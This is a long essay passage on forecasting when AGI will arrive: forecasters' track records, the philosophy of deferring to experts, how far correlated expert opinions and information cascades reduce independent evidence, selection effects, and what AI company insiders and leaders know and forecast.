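The recent scores also come from a few years in which AI sped up, so anyone inclined to predict fast progress would have scored well, whatever their reasons. Different forecasters did well in other periods. Before 1980, the people who made bold public predictions were the ones who were wrong. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers six years later, and the overall impression was that the researchers had got the pace "just right".

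The step from test scores to AGI is the weakest, and some direct evidence counts against it. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher test scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected HLMI later did slightly better, though Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be due to chance. In the persuasion tournament, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Those views concern risk rather than dates, but they are also long-range judgements that people would like to check against short-range forecasting skill.

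The link is missing partly because people can agree about test scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, whose timeline was decades longer than Lifland's. A crucial part of their disagreement was over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI, which no number of correctly predicted scores would settle.

The journalist Kevin Roose, quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, thought that one or more companies would claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. His prediction came true when Huang and Brockman made their announcements in September 2026, but a prediction about what companies will claim can be correct whether or not anyone has built AGI.

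AI systems that make forecasts now have the same problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but nobody yet knows how quickly that skill fades on less ordinary ones. They give outsiders a cheap source of good short-range forecasts, but they don't make anyone's predicted date for AGI easier to check.

For questions about the next year or so, the records still support extending the recent trend and being suspicious of any expert who expects it to break without saying why. They also count against late AGI dates that wrongly assumed AI would still be poor at mathematics and programming in 2026. Someone who said 2060 for that reason should change the date, but someone who said it because they think organisations, robots or long projects will be the hard part has much less reason to.

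For everyone else, the adjustment should be small. If the forecasting record has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of AGI by 2030, which seems generous given how loosely the two are connected, a credence of 20% rises to 27%. Readers who have already updated on the proofs and test scores should move less than that, because the record consists of the same events. The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance.

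## When it is reasonable to defer to AI researchers

Few people have time to check a trend model or score a hundred forecasters, so most borrow a date from someone who works on AI. Borrowing a credence because of whose it is, without assessing the reasons behind it, is called deference. The argument for deferring to AI researchers has four premises:

1. AI researchers know more about machine learning than outsiders do.
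2. What they know bears on when AGI will arrive.
3. What they say about AGI reports what they know.
4. Outsiders can tell which researchers to trust.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should replace their own date for AGI with the researchers' date. The first premise is hard to dispute. The others are only partly true, and the second is the weakest.

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) made the classic case for deference in *Epistemic Dependence*. He argued that experts' superior knowledge gives them rational authority over laypeople, so that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". He thought this deference had to be blind because laypeople lack the experts' reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that people who lack an expert's reasons can still have good reasons to think that the expert has good ones. For example, a patient who can't read an X-ray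 may know that her doctor's last ten diagnoses were right.

### What AI researchers are experts in

Knowing more than most people doesn't make someone an expert. *What Do Experts Know* gives the example of an undergraduate who has taken a chemistry course. Goldman says an expert must also have many true beliefs about the subject and the skill to use them to answer new questions. He separates a field's primary questions, which its researchers are trying to answer, from secondary questions about what evidence exists and how prominent people interpret it.

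Kokotajlo and Erdil are both experts on the secondary questions about AGI timelines, which concern the existing evidence and arguments. But their answers to the primary question, when AGI will arrive, differ so much that they can't both know the answer. Many machine learning researchers aren't experts on either kind of question. For example, someone who has spent ten years making image models run faster on phones may never have read a timeline model.

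AGI forecasts also depend on things that AI researchers have no special knowledge of. An accountant, for example, knows far more than an AI researcher about what accounting involves. In Elga's account (*Reflection and Disagreement*, 2007), even someone who defers completely to an adviser, treating her as a guru, should believe what the adviser would believe if she also had that person's extra evidence. The accountant should therefore ask what the researcher would think if she, too, knew what accounting involves.

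Accountants might well give a later date than AI researchers for when machines will master accounting. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 which jobs machines would master last, they most often named jobs like their own. People seem to see difficulties in their own work that they miss in other people's. But accountants, like researchers, can overrate how hard their own work is for a machine.

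### Skill at building and skill at forecasting

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, and Klein had studied firefighters who judged well under pressure, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough that what the expert notices reliably indicates what will happen. The expert also needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't.

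People who build AI systems meet the conditions fairly well, since training runs follow regular patterns and researchers often learn within days that an idea is bad. If a researcher who has done hundreds of runs has a hunch that a training method won't work, it is reasonable to believe her even if she can't say why. But she may forecast AGI only once in her career and retire before learning whether she was right. The trends behind such forecasts are fairly regular, but nobody has seen what happens when they reach the level AGI needs. The date also depends on chip supplies, investors and governments, and building AI teaches people little about those.

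Kahneman and Klein also warned that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, without noticing where their skill ends. A researcher's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether their forecast is good. Hinton, for example, was right about neural networks but wrongly predicted that they would soon outperform radiologists.

These conditions are about intuition, so they don't apply to the steps of an explicit forecasting model that are based on measurements. But even in the AI Futures Project's model, somebody has to judge what time horizon or coding uplift would amount to full automation, and nobody has had feedback on that judgment.

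An outsider can rely heavily on AI researchers about whether a new result is a real advance, and to a fair degree about what next year's models will do. Researchers have much less of an advantage over outsiders when forecasting something ten years away. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* is more pessimistic about experts in general, citing evidence that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices', or even than chance. This goes too far for AI, at least over short periods, because Todd found that AI experts had forecast recent progress better than the public had.

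### Whether to prefer superforecasters

If forecasting is a skill of its own, perhaps outsiders should defer to superforecasters. The date of AGI depends on technology, money and politics, and nobody is an expert on all three. Superforecasters have shown they can give sensible probabilities on a wide range of subjects. They were also selected for accuracy, whereas many people in AI chose their careers because they already thought AI would matter enormously.

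However, superforecasters have a poor record on AI, and they mostly proved their skill on geopolitical questions that resolved within about a year. Some AI safety researchers report that the superforecasters they have met know little about AI and rely on base rates, such as how rarely a new technology has threatened everyone. A former Metaculus employee found that many had barely heard the arguments that AI might be transformative and weren't curious about them. This would matter a lot if it were typical, because a forecaster's disagreement is evidence against an argument only if the forecaster has considered it.

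The critics judge superforecasters partly by whether they accept the critics' own arguments, which is somewhat circular. Ignorance also can't fully explain the superforecasters' disagreement, since those in the 2022 persuasion tournament spent four months hearing the other side. By spring 2026, it made little difference whether one deferred to superforecasters or experts, because the two groups on the LEAP panel gave similar dates for AGI.

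### What researchers say and what they know

The third premise doesn't hold for anyone whose public forecast differs from their private one, and people at AI companies may have financial reasons to misstate theirs. Sincere forecasts can mislead too. Researchers in AI Impacts' surveys gave dates decades apart depending on how the question was worded, so many of them probably made up an answer on the spot.

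Some forecasters give a number that takes their colleagues' opinions into account, as Kokotajlo did with the doubling time for coding uplift. Others report only their own impression and leave readers to allow for the chance that it is wrong. Two researchers who agree about all the evidence could therefore state quite different credences.

### Choosing between researchers

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, the number of other experts who agree with them, other people's assessments of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

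Novices usually can't check an expert's premises, but Goldman thinks they can notice which expert answers the other side's objections. He warns against relying on quick, smooth delivery, because a well-coached witness can manage that too. In a debate like Erdil and Kokotajlo's, where both speakers have heard most of the objections before, a listener may find that both answer them.

Non-experts can also try to judge the issue itself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this approach "extremely unpromising", because training gives experts a significant advantage. That seems right for particle physics, but the AGI debate is partly about matters in which machine learning researchers have no such advantage, such as how long companies take to reorganise around a new technology.

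Counting the experts on each side helps only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are. AI researchers also disagree too much about when AGI will arrive for a count to settle the question.

Credentials also don't settle which researchers to defer to. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, yet they disagree about how close today's language models have come to human intelligence. The award shows that all three are outstanding researchers, but no institution certifies skill at forecasting AGI, and it would be hard to design a test for it.

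Goldman illustrates how interests can bias research with a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. AI companies also gain when their product looks promising, and academics known for doubting AI have a reputation to protect. Goldman adds that a whole field can be biased, for instance if its members habitually exaggerate their results to win funding. Agreement among them then makes the bias harder to spot.

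Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. In 2000, ordinary people couldn't tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about the subject. Predictions about AI test scores and revenue can be checked in the same way, but accuracy about them has so far been a weak guide to who is right about AGI. The arrival of AGI might not be so easy to check, since experts already disagree about whether it has happened.

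### Replacing one's own view or adding to it

According to the pre-emption view, which Joseph Raz developed for political authority and Linda Zagzebski extended to belief, an outsider who finds a trustworthy researcher should let the researcher's opinion replace her own reasons. Zagzebski compares this to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority still knows she is in a hurry, but she doesn't weigh that against the light. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects pre-emption and argues that experts are better understood as advisers, whose opinions are evidence to weigh with everything else.

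Raz's main argument is that people who sometimes overrule a better judge will be wrong more often than if they had always followed that judge. Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

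Raz's argument works for yes-or-no answers but less well for credences. Suppose a researcher is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions about AI, an outsider is right about 60%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the researcher is right 73% of the time (0.32/0.44), so the outsider should always side with the researcher. But when they agree, the researcher is right 86% of the time (0.48/0.56). An outsider who practises pre-emption is 80% confident in both cases. One who weighs both opinions is 73% confident in the researcher's answer when they disagree and 86% when they agree, and gets a slightly better Brier score (0.156 compared with 0.160).

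That gain is small, and outsiders who overrate themselves will lose far more. Someone who is right 60% of the time but thinks she is right 90% of the time will trust her own judgement in every disagreement, so her accuracy will stay at 60% when deferring could have raised it to 80%.

Zagzebski allows people to treat someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that this will serve them better than working things out alone. Lackey objects that people can meet this condition while deferring to bad authorities. A member of a white supremacist group could meet it, for example, because the group's beliefs have shaped the member's judgement. A much milder version of this problem is common with AGI. Someone whose friends all work at AI companies, or all think AI is hype, will probably find on reflection that those friends seem trustworthy.

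Lackey also argues that people who have set aside their own evidence can't reject an authority's outrageous claims. *Preemptive Authority* answers that outrageous claims are sometimes true, and that pre-emption still allows people to reject some of them. Schmidt's forecast about a Millennium Prize problem sounded outrageous to Marcus but came true. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends a version of expert authority designed to avoid Lackey's criticisms.

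For the date of AGI, Lackey's model of experts as advisers is better than pre-emption, in which an expert's judgment replaces the outsider's own. Pre-emption requires an expert who is clearly more reliable than the outsider on the question, and the weakness of the second premise makes it doubtful that anyone is.

### When the advisers disagree

Philosophers have mostly discussed disagreement from the point of view of the people who disagree. In David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One works out that they owe $43 each and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks that both should become much less confident in their answers, and that neither may use the disputed calculation as evidence that the other made a mistake.

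Elga defends a similar rule, the equal weight view, for epistemic peers (people who are equally likely to be right). Without it, a person could treat every disagreement with a peer as evidence that they are the better thinker, which he considers absurd. Kelly (2010) disagrees. He argues that the quality of the original reasoning also matters, so the friend who did the sum correctly has better grounds for her answer than the one who didn't.

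Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Under the equal weight view, two peers with those estimates should both move to roughly 35%, but neither has. They may not regard each other as peers on this subject. Elga accepts that people in messy disputes also disagree about many related questions, which can give each of them reason to think the other less reliable.

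An outsider with no view on those connected questions can't use that defence. If nothing else favours either man, 35% is a sensible place to start, and the outsider would need a reason to adopt Kokotajlo's or Erdil's number instead. Such a reason is hard to find because, as Lackey notes, people who disagree widely about a subject often also disagree about who the experts are.

### How far to defer to Yudkowsky

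These ideas are hard to apply to a real person, as a dispute in June 2022 shows. Yudkowsky had recently written that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, which frightened many readers. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argued that they should give his estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had thought about AI risk for a long time. The clearest evidence in this essay on risk was about dates.

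In 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel added some more disputable examples, including Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson and several arguments for AI risk that Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had greatly overrated. As far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account.

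Critics replied that Yudkowsky was barely out of his teens when he made the two predictions that clearly failed, had long since disowned his writing from those years, and had called the AI date "only a guess". He and many other researchers still held the later views, so only readers who already disagreed with him would count those as mistakes. Garfinkel had also said openly that he picked the examples because they were bad, and a search like that would embarrass almost anyone who had published bold predictions for twenty years.

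Garfinkel later conceded that the essay hadn't done enough to support its conclusion about how much to defer. But he stood by the nanotechnology example, because Yudkowsky had devoted years of work to that belief and it closely resembled his current belief that a new technology will soon kill everyone. This seems fair, since a failed prediction is still part of someone's track record after they disown it. However, people who can explain what they learned from a failed prediction are less likely to repeat the mistake.

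The commenters also argued about what people who defer to Yudkowsky should take from him. AI researcher Richard Ngo wanted people to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give his overall view considerable weight. Fellow researcher Rohin Shah objected that exact probabilities matter to people making decisions. For example, preventing an engineered pandemic matters in only one case out of 10,000 if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, but in more than half of cases if that chance is below 50%.

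In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, Ngo (2022) responded that people should combine thinkers' advice rather than their credences. In one example, a student is deciding whether to apply to MIT. One adviser thinks she will probably get in but regret going, and another thinks she probably won't get in but would love it. Suppose the first adviser gives her a 90% chance of getting in and a 10% chance of being happy there if she does, and the second gives 10% and 90%. Each adviser then sees a 9% chance that she gets in and is happy. If she averages their credences first, she gets 50% for each step and 25% for both, which is far higher than either adviser's estimate.

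The same thing can happen to anyone who averages several people's dates for AGI and, separately, their views on what will follow. Ngo's method is less helpful to someone who just wants to know how likely AGI is by 2035. Yudkowsky isn't much help with that either, because he avoids naming particular years, thinking that doing so is bad for his thinking.

### The case against deferring at all

Some people in the field think outsiders shouldn't defer at all on a question this important. Someone who copies a date doesn't know what would change it. A reader who had copied 2032 from Lifland's forecast for full coding automation couldn't tell what METR's report on Anthropic meant for that date, and had to wait for Lifland to say. Deference also hides the reasons behind a forecast. If a hundred people repeat one forecaster's date, they repeat any mistake behind it, and few of them could find it.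 Ngo worries about groups in which everyone gets their opinions from everyone else.

One reason to defer is that few people can assess the underlying evidence themselves. METR's staff remained very uncertain even after seeing inside Anthropic, and a nurse with two free evenings is unlikely to do better. Garfinkel has suggested that someone with only ten hours to study a technical risk might do best to spend most of them working out whom to trust.

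Much of this conflict goes away if people keep two credences. Suppose the nurse reads a little and thinks AGI by 2035 is 10% likely. She then raises this to 30% because researchers she has reason to trust give much higher numbers. She should use the 30% when deciding whether to retrain, but give friends the 10% and her reasons for it, explaining that it is her own impression. Otherwise, a friend who has read the same researchers could count their opinions twice.

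## How many independent opinions the experts' agreement contains

If twenty AI researchers tell the nurse that AGI will probably arrive by 2035, she has twenty separate pieces of evidence only if they reached that date independently. If nineteen of them got it from the twentieth, as with the followers of Goldman's guru, she has one. Most real cases fall in between, because experts do some thinking of their own but also read the same reports and each other's work.

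Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Two researchers each tell her, correctly, that the evidence they have seen has a likelihood ratio of 6. If she multiplies by 6 twice, she gets odds of 36 to 9, or 80%. But suppose both had read the same METR report, which was worth a factor of 3, and each also had private evidence worth a factor of 2. Their combined likelihood ratio is then 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, which gives 57%. If they had seen all the same evidence, it would be 6, which gives 40%. Clemen (1987) studied this problem in *Combining Overlapping Information*.

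### The effective number of opinions

For dates, a simple formula gives the size of the discount. Treat each expert's date as the true date plus an error. Suppose that every expert's error has the same variance (the average squared error) and that every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0, and if everyone makes the same error, ρ is 1. The average of n such dates is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

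effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 20/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent experts. A correlation of 0.5 means that half the variance in their errors comes from something they share, such as an assumption about how far current methods will go. Averaging reduces the errors specific to each expert but not the shared error. If each expert is typically off by ten years, the average of 20 independent experts would typically be off by 2.2 years, compared with 7.2 years at a correlation of 0.5.

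| Correlation of errors | 5 experts | 20 experts | 1,714 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 1,714 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The last column uses the number of researchers who answered AI Impacts' HLMI question in 2023. Even if the correlation between their errors (ρ) were only 0.1, they would be equivalent to about ten independent people. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many experts there are. Clemen and Winkler (1985) called such upper bounds "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

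*How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) examines what one more expert adds. Under the formula, a 21st expert of the same kind raises the effective number from 1.905 to 1.909. An equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to the group's would raise it by one, and should get about a third of the total weight. Someone who has already heard from several forecasters in one circle will therefore learn much more from a competent outsider than from another member.

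The formula assumes that the experts are equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated, and that their errors are as likely to be early as late. None of these assumptions is quite true of AGI forecasters, who vary in skill and belong to different schools of thought. Clemen and Winkler paid special attention to normally distributed errors, whereas AGI timelines have long tails of late dates.

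The correlation is also between the experts' errors, not their opinions. If two experts both say 2031 and are both right, they agree but share no error. In fields where the answers become known, researchers can measure the correlation by checking whether experts tend to miss in the same direction, but nobody can do that for AGI yet. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament both underestimated AI progress, which suggests that the correlation is above zero. The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration.

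### How a few early opinions become many

People can come to share an opinion even when everyone reasons well. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes cascades, which begin when it becomes rational for people to copy those before them regardless of their own information.

Suppose people take turns saying whether AGI will arrive by 2035, and yes and no are equally likely to be right. Each person has a private hunch that is right 70% of the time, and hears the earlier answers but not the reasons for them. Ann goes first and reports her hunch, and Bob goes second. If Ann says yes and Bob's hunch is also yes, he says yes. If his hunch is no, the two hunches cancel out and he tosses a coin.

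Suppose Ann and Bob both say yes. Carol should then say yes even if her own hunch is no, because Ann's hunch was certainly yes and Bob's probably was. Since Carol would have said yes either way, Dan learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position she was, so he says yes whatever his own hunch is, and so does everyone after him. In a poll of a hundred people, nearly all would say yes, based only on Ann's and Bob's hunches.

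With hunches that are right with probability p, the chance that the crowd ends up copying the right answer is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

which is 75% when p is 0.7. So a hundred people who copy in this way are hardly more reliable than one person with a hunch. Had they all announced their hunches, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

A respected forecaster makes this worse. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues point out that if Ann is known to be even slightly better informed than the others, Bob copies her at once and the whole crowd repeats a single hunch. The judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, which limits this effect. Overconfident people can also help, because they report their own hunches when more modest people would have copied.

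AGI timelines probably don't produce pure cascades. According to the 2021 review, people need not copy each other completely when they can give finely graded answers. Someone who hears 2032 and has private doubts can say 2034, and others can learn from the difference. Many forecasters also publish their reasons, so readers can use the evidence as well as the conclusion. But people often reduce a timeline to "short" or "long", and whether to change career is a yes-or-no decision, so some information is still lost.

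Cascades are also fragile, because the people in them know that little evidence supports them, and a modest piece of public news can reverse them. METR's report on Anthropic was substantial evidence, so people who shortened their timelines in November 2026 because they had read it weren't just copying one another, though the burst might look like a cascade. They were still all relying on the same report.

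### Asking people whom they defer to

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that something like a cascade was happening among people worried about AI. Few of them had worked out their own date, and Clarke feared that they were treating one another's estimates as independent when all the estimates came from perhaps ten people. Clarke suggested that people say how they got their number, for example that they "just defer to Ajeya's timelines" or that they spent half an hour putting their own figures into her model.

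The post came with a survey, which 91 readers of two online forums answered in October 2022. In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) reported whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. The most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondents themselves, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano came next. Clarke then grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's biological anchors model together, because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. A reader who deferred to Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano would therefore have been relying on fewer than three independent opinions.

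Respondents named a wider variety of people than Clarke had expected, though some of those people may have deferred to Cotra or Kokotajlo in turn. The respondents also chose to take part, and having one's own view is more flattering than admitting to deferring. One commenter warned that people may think they are responding to technical reasons when they are deferring to whoever gave them. The reasons people hear are also filtered, since a person who expects AGI soon may not mention the best arguments against it.

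Some people try to keep their own impressions separate from the views they would hold after deferring to others. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked safety researchers in 2023 and early 2024 to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring. One AI safety researcher, who sees an even chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, usually states probabilities close to those they held before deferring, to avoid information cascades. Deferring would make that researcher's timeline a bit wider and its median a bit later.

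Without this practice, a group can seem to agree more than its evidence warrants. Suppose three forecasters' own impressions of the chance of AGI by 2035 are 10%, 30% and 80%. If each moves halfway towards their average of 40%, they will report 25%, 35% and 60%. The average hasn't changed and nobody has learned anything about AI, but the gap between the highest and lowest has halved.

### Three kinds of selection

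Forecasters who never spoke to one another could still give a misleading picture if their views affected whether anyone heard from them. People who expect intelligent machines soon have more reason to enter AI research. Among those who know the field, people who think AGI is close have more reason to spend months studying when it will arrive than people who think it is more than a century away. Journalists and friends are then more likely to repeat a startling date than a distant one.

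These effects multiply. Suppose that 20% of well-informed people expect AGI within ten years, so the odds that a randomly chosen one does are 1 to 4. If such people are twice as likely as the rest to enter AI research, the odds among researchers are 2 to 4. If the researchers among them are three times as likely to study timelines, the odds among forecasters are 6 to 4. If others repeat their forecasts three times as often, the odds for a forecast that reaches the public are 18 to 4. A view held by one informed person in five then accounts for 82% of what outsiders hear, although nobody has lied or made a mistake. (The numbers are invented.)

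Surveying all AI researchers corrects for whose dates get repeated and who studies timelines, but not for who entered the field. Including people outside AI research corrects for that too, but some of them know less about the subject. Selection can also reflect knowledge. If people start studying timelines because they have noticed real evidence that AGI is close, an outsider who discounts the entire gap between their forecasts and everyone else's will discard that evidence.

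A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. It covers 59 people who attended that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting, and agreed to share their answers. Asked when there would be an even chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, they gave a median answer of 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045.

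Two months later, the experts on the LEAP panel gave their conditional median of 2050. The definitions of AGI differ, but much of the 17-year gap probably comes from who was asked. One critic thought the invited circle represented only about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk, and complained that the organisers had recommended memos by some of its central figures. The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for certain views, but replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

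The narrow spread can also mislead because it is a spread of medians, and people with similar medians may all be very unsure. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2195. If the 59 leaders' errors were correlated at 0.5, their forecasts would contain about as much information as two independent opinions, each of which might be nearly as uncertain as Kokotajlo's.

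### Whether the methods are independent

Sarma and colleagues argue that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power are independent methods, and that the evidence for an earlier arrival is stronger because all three have moved towards earlier dates. The methods work very differently, but they share many of their inputs.

The researchers who answered the 2023 survey and the forecasters on Metaculus had all seen ChatGPT and GPT-4. The Metaculus forecasters can also read the surveys and the forecasting models. A team in the persuasion tournament deferred partly to Metaculus, and the AI Futures Project's model uses both METR's measurements and the opinions of AI company researchers. A single METR result could therefore shift a model, a market and a panel, and each could shift slightly again when its forecasters noticed that the others had moved.

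Sarma and colleagues recognise this circularity in another of their signals, company spending, because the firms that invest most are often the ones predicting AGI soonest. They are less strict about a European policy assessment that AGI was plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. They call it independent but say it reviewed "the same evidence", which means it can catch errors in an earlier review but doesn't add new evidence.

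Language models are also becoming a shared input. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of Sarma and colleagues' review, with people directing and checking the work, and a newer Claude model wrote most of the report on the summit survey. If a few models draft most summaries of the field, some of the agreement between those summaries will come from the models.

The agreement between methods is still informative because their characteristic faults differ. Odd resolution rules can distort Metaculus forecasts but not a survey, and a bad guess about the human brain can spoil Cotra's model without affecting a market. When all three move the same way, a fault in one method is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the agreement can't rule out a shared mistake, such as reading too much into progress on tasks that a computer can check. Three methods whose errors have a correlation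 of 0.7 provide only as much information as 1.25 independent methods. The methods also agree much more on the direction of change than on the date, since the 2023 survey's date of 2047 is well over a decade later than recent Metaculus forecasts.

### Shared opinions can be right

Defenders of the experts can accept all this and reply that people who share good evidence ought to agree. Doctors who have all read the same large drug trial aren't independent, but a patient would be foolish to ignore them for that reason. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had said AI was about to reach a certain milestone because smart people they trusted thought so. The commenter spoke to a couple of those people, who had heard it from others, and found that the claim went back to Hassabis and came true about a year later.

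Dependence among the experts also doesn't show whether their forecasts are too early or too late. In the formula, a higher correlation makes the average less accurate, but the error is equally likely in either direction. An outsider who learns that twenty forecasters amount to only two independent opinions should become less sure of their date, but has no reason yet to prefer a later one. The same applies to people who expect AGI late. If the superforecasters of 2022 shared a habit of looking to past failed predictions, their agreement also contained fewer independent opinions than their number suggested.

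Selection is different, because the kinds described above mostly favour early dates. Outsiders therefore have some reason to expect AGI later than the forecasts they hear suggest. How much later depends on how much of the selection reflects knowledge, which nobody has measured.

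## What company insiders know and how far their word can be checked

Much of the evidence that forecasters share is public. People who work at the leading AI companies have also seen things that almost nobody else has, so an outsider might learn more from one of them than from a dozen forecasters who have all read the same reports. But their jobs also give them reasons to exaggerate what they know, play it down or keep quiet about it.

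### What insiders can see

Insiders use new models before the public does, and some that the public never gets. A model can already be helping to build its successor while outsiders are still studying the one before it. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make it much harder to believe that its models made a single jump, with Mythos, and otherwise improved at their old pace. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at the public models could still argue this.

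Insiders also know how much computing power their company plans to buy, how its latest training runs went and how much work its staff now hand to AI. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

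This knowledge is more useful for short forecasts than for long ones. If insiders are six months ahead of everyone else, they have already seen half of the progress that a one-year forecast of AI's abilities has to predict, but only the first twentieth of the period that matters for whether AGI will arrive within ten years. Most insiders also see this early progress at only one company.

### What company leaders forecast

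Amodei avoids the term AGI and forecasts "powerful AI" instead. Such AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do remotely. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but might take much longer. Altman told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years off. By superintelligence he meant AI that would eventually do better research than the best scientists and run a large company better than any executive.

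Shane Legg has become more confident about minimal AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. His new estimate, which he called provisional, is a 65% chance that it arrives before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, November 2026).

| Leader | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Powerful AI | Possibly 2027 or early 2028, possibly much later |
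| Altman, OpenAI | Early superintelligence | Possibly around 2028 |
| Altman, OpenAI | A true automated AI researcher | Company goal for March 2028 |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg, Google DeepMind | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |

Only Legg's date comes with a probability, so these dates may agree less closely than they appear to. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of reaching a milestone in two years can honestly say it could be two years away. Altman's date for an automated researcher is a goal, which OpenAI set in October 2025 while admitting that the company might totally fail to meet it. Leaders' forecasts of recent progress have been slightly too optimistic, and nobody can yet score the dates given here.

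### Which way the incentives push

Outsiders often assume that everyone at an AI company gains from saying AGI is near. Fundraising supports this view. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and investors will pay more for them if they think its product will soon do most mental work. Recruitment probably pushes the same way, since a talented researcher is more likely to take a job now if they think the next two years will be decisive.

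A company that wants government contracts or limits on foreign rivals gains from a sense of urgency about AGI, while one that fears having to get a licence for each new model gains from calm.

A company may also want to stay below the limits in its own safety policy. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company crosses it if progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, or if Anthropic expects it to. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI and not from extra computing power.

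In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

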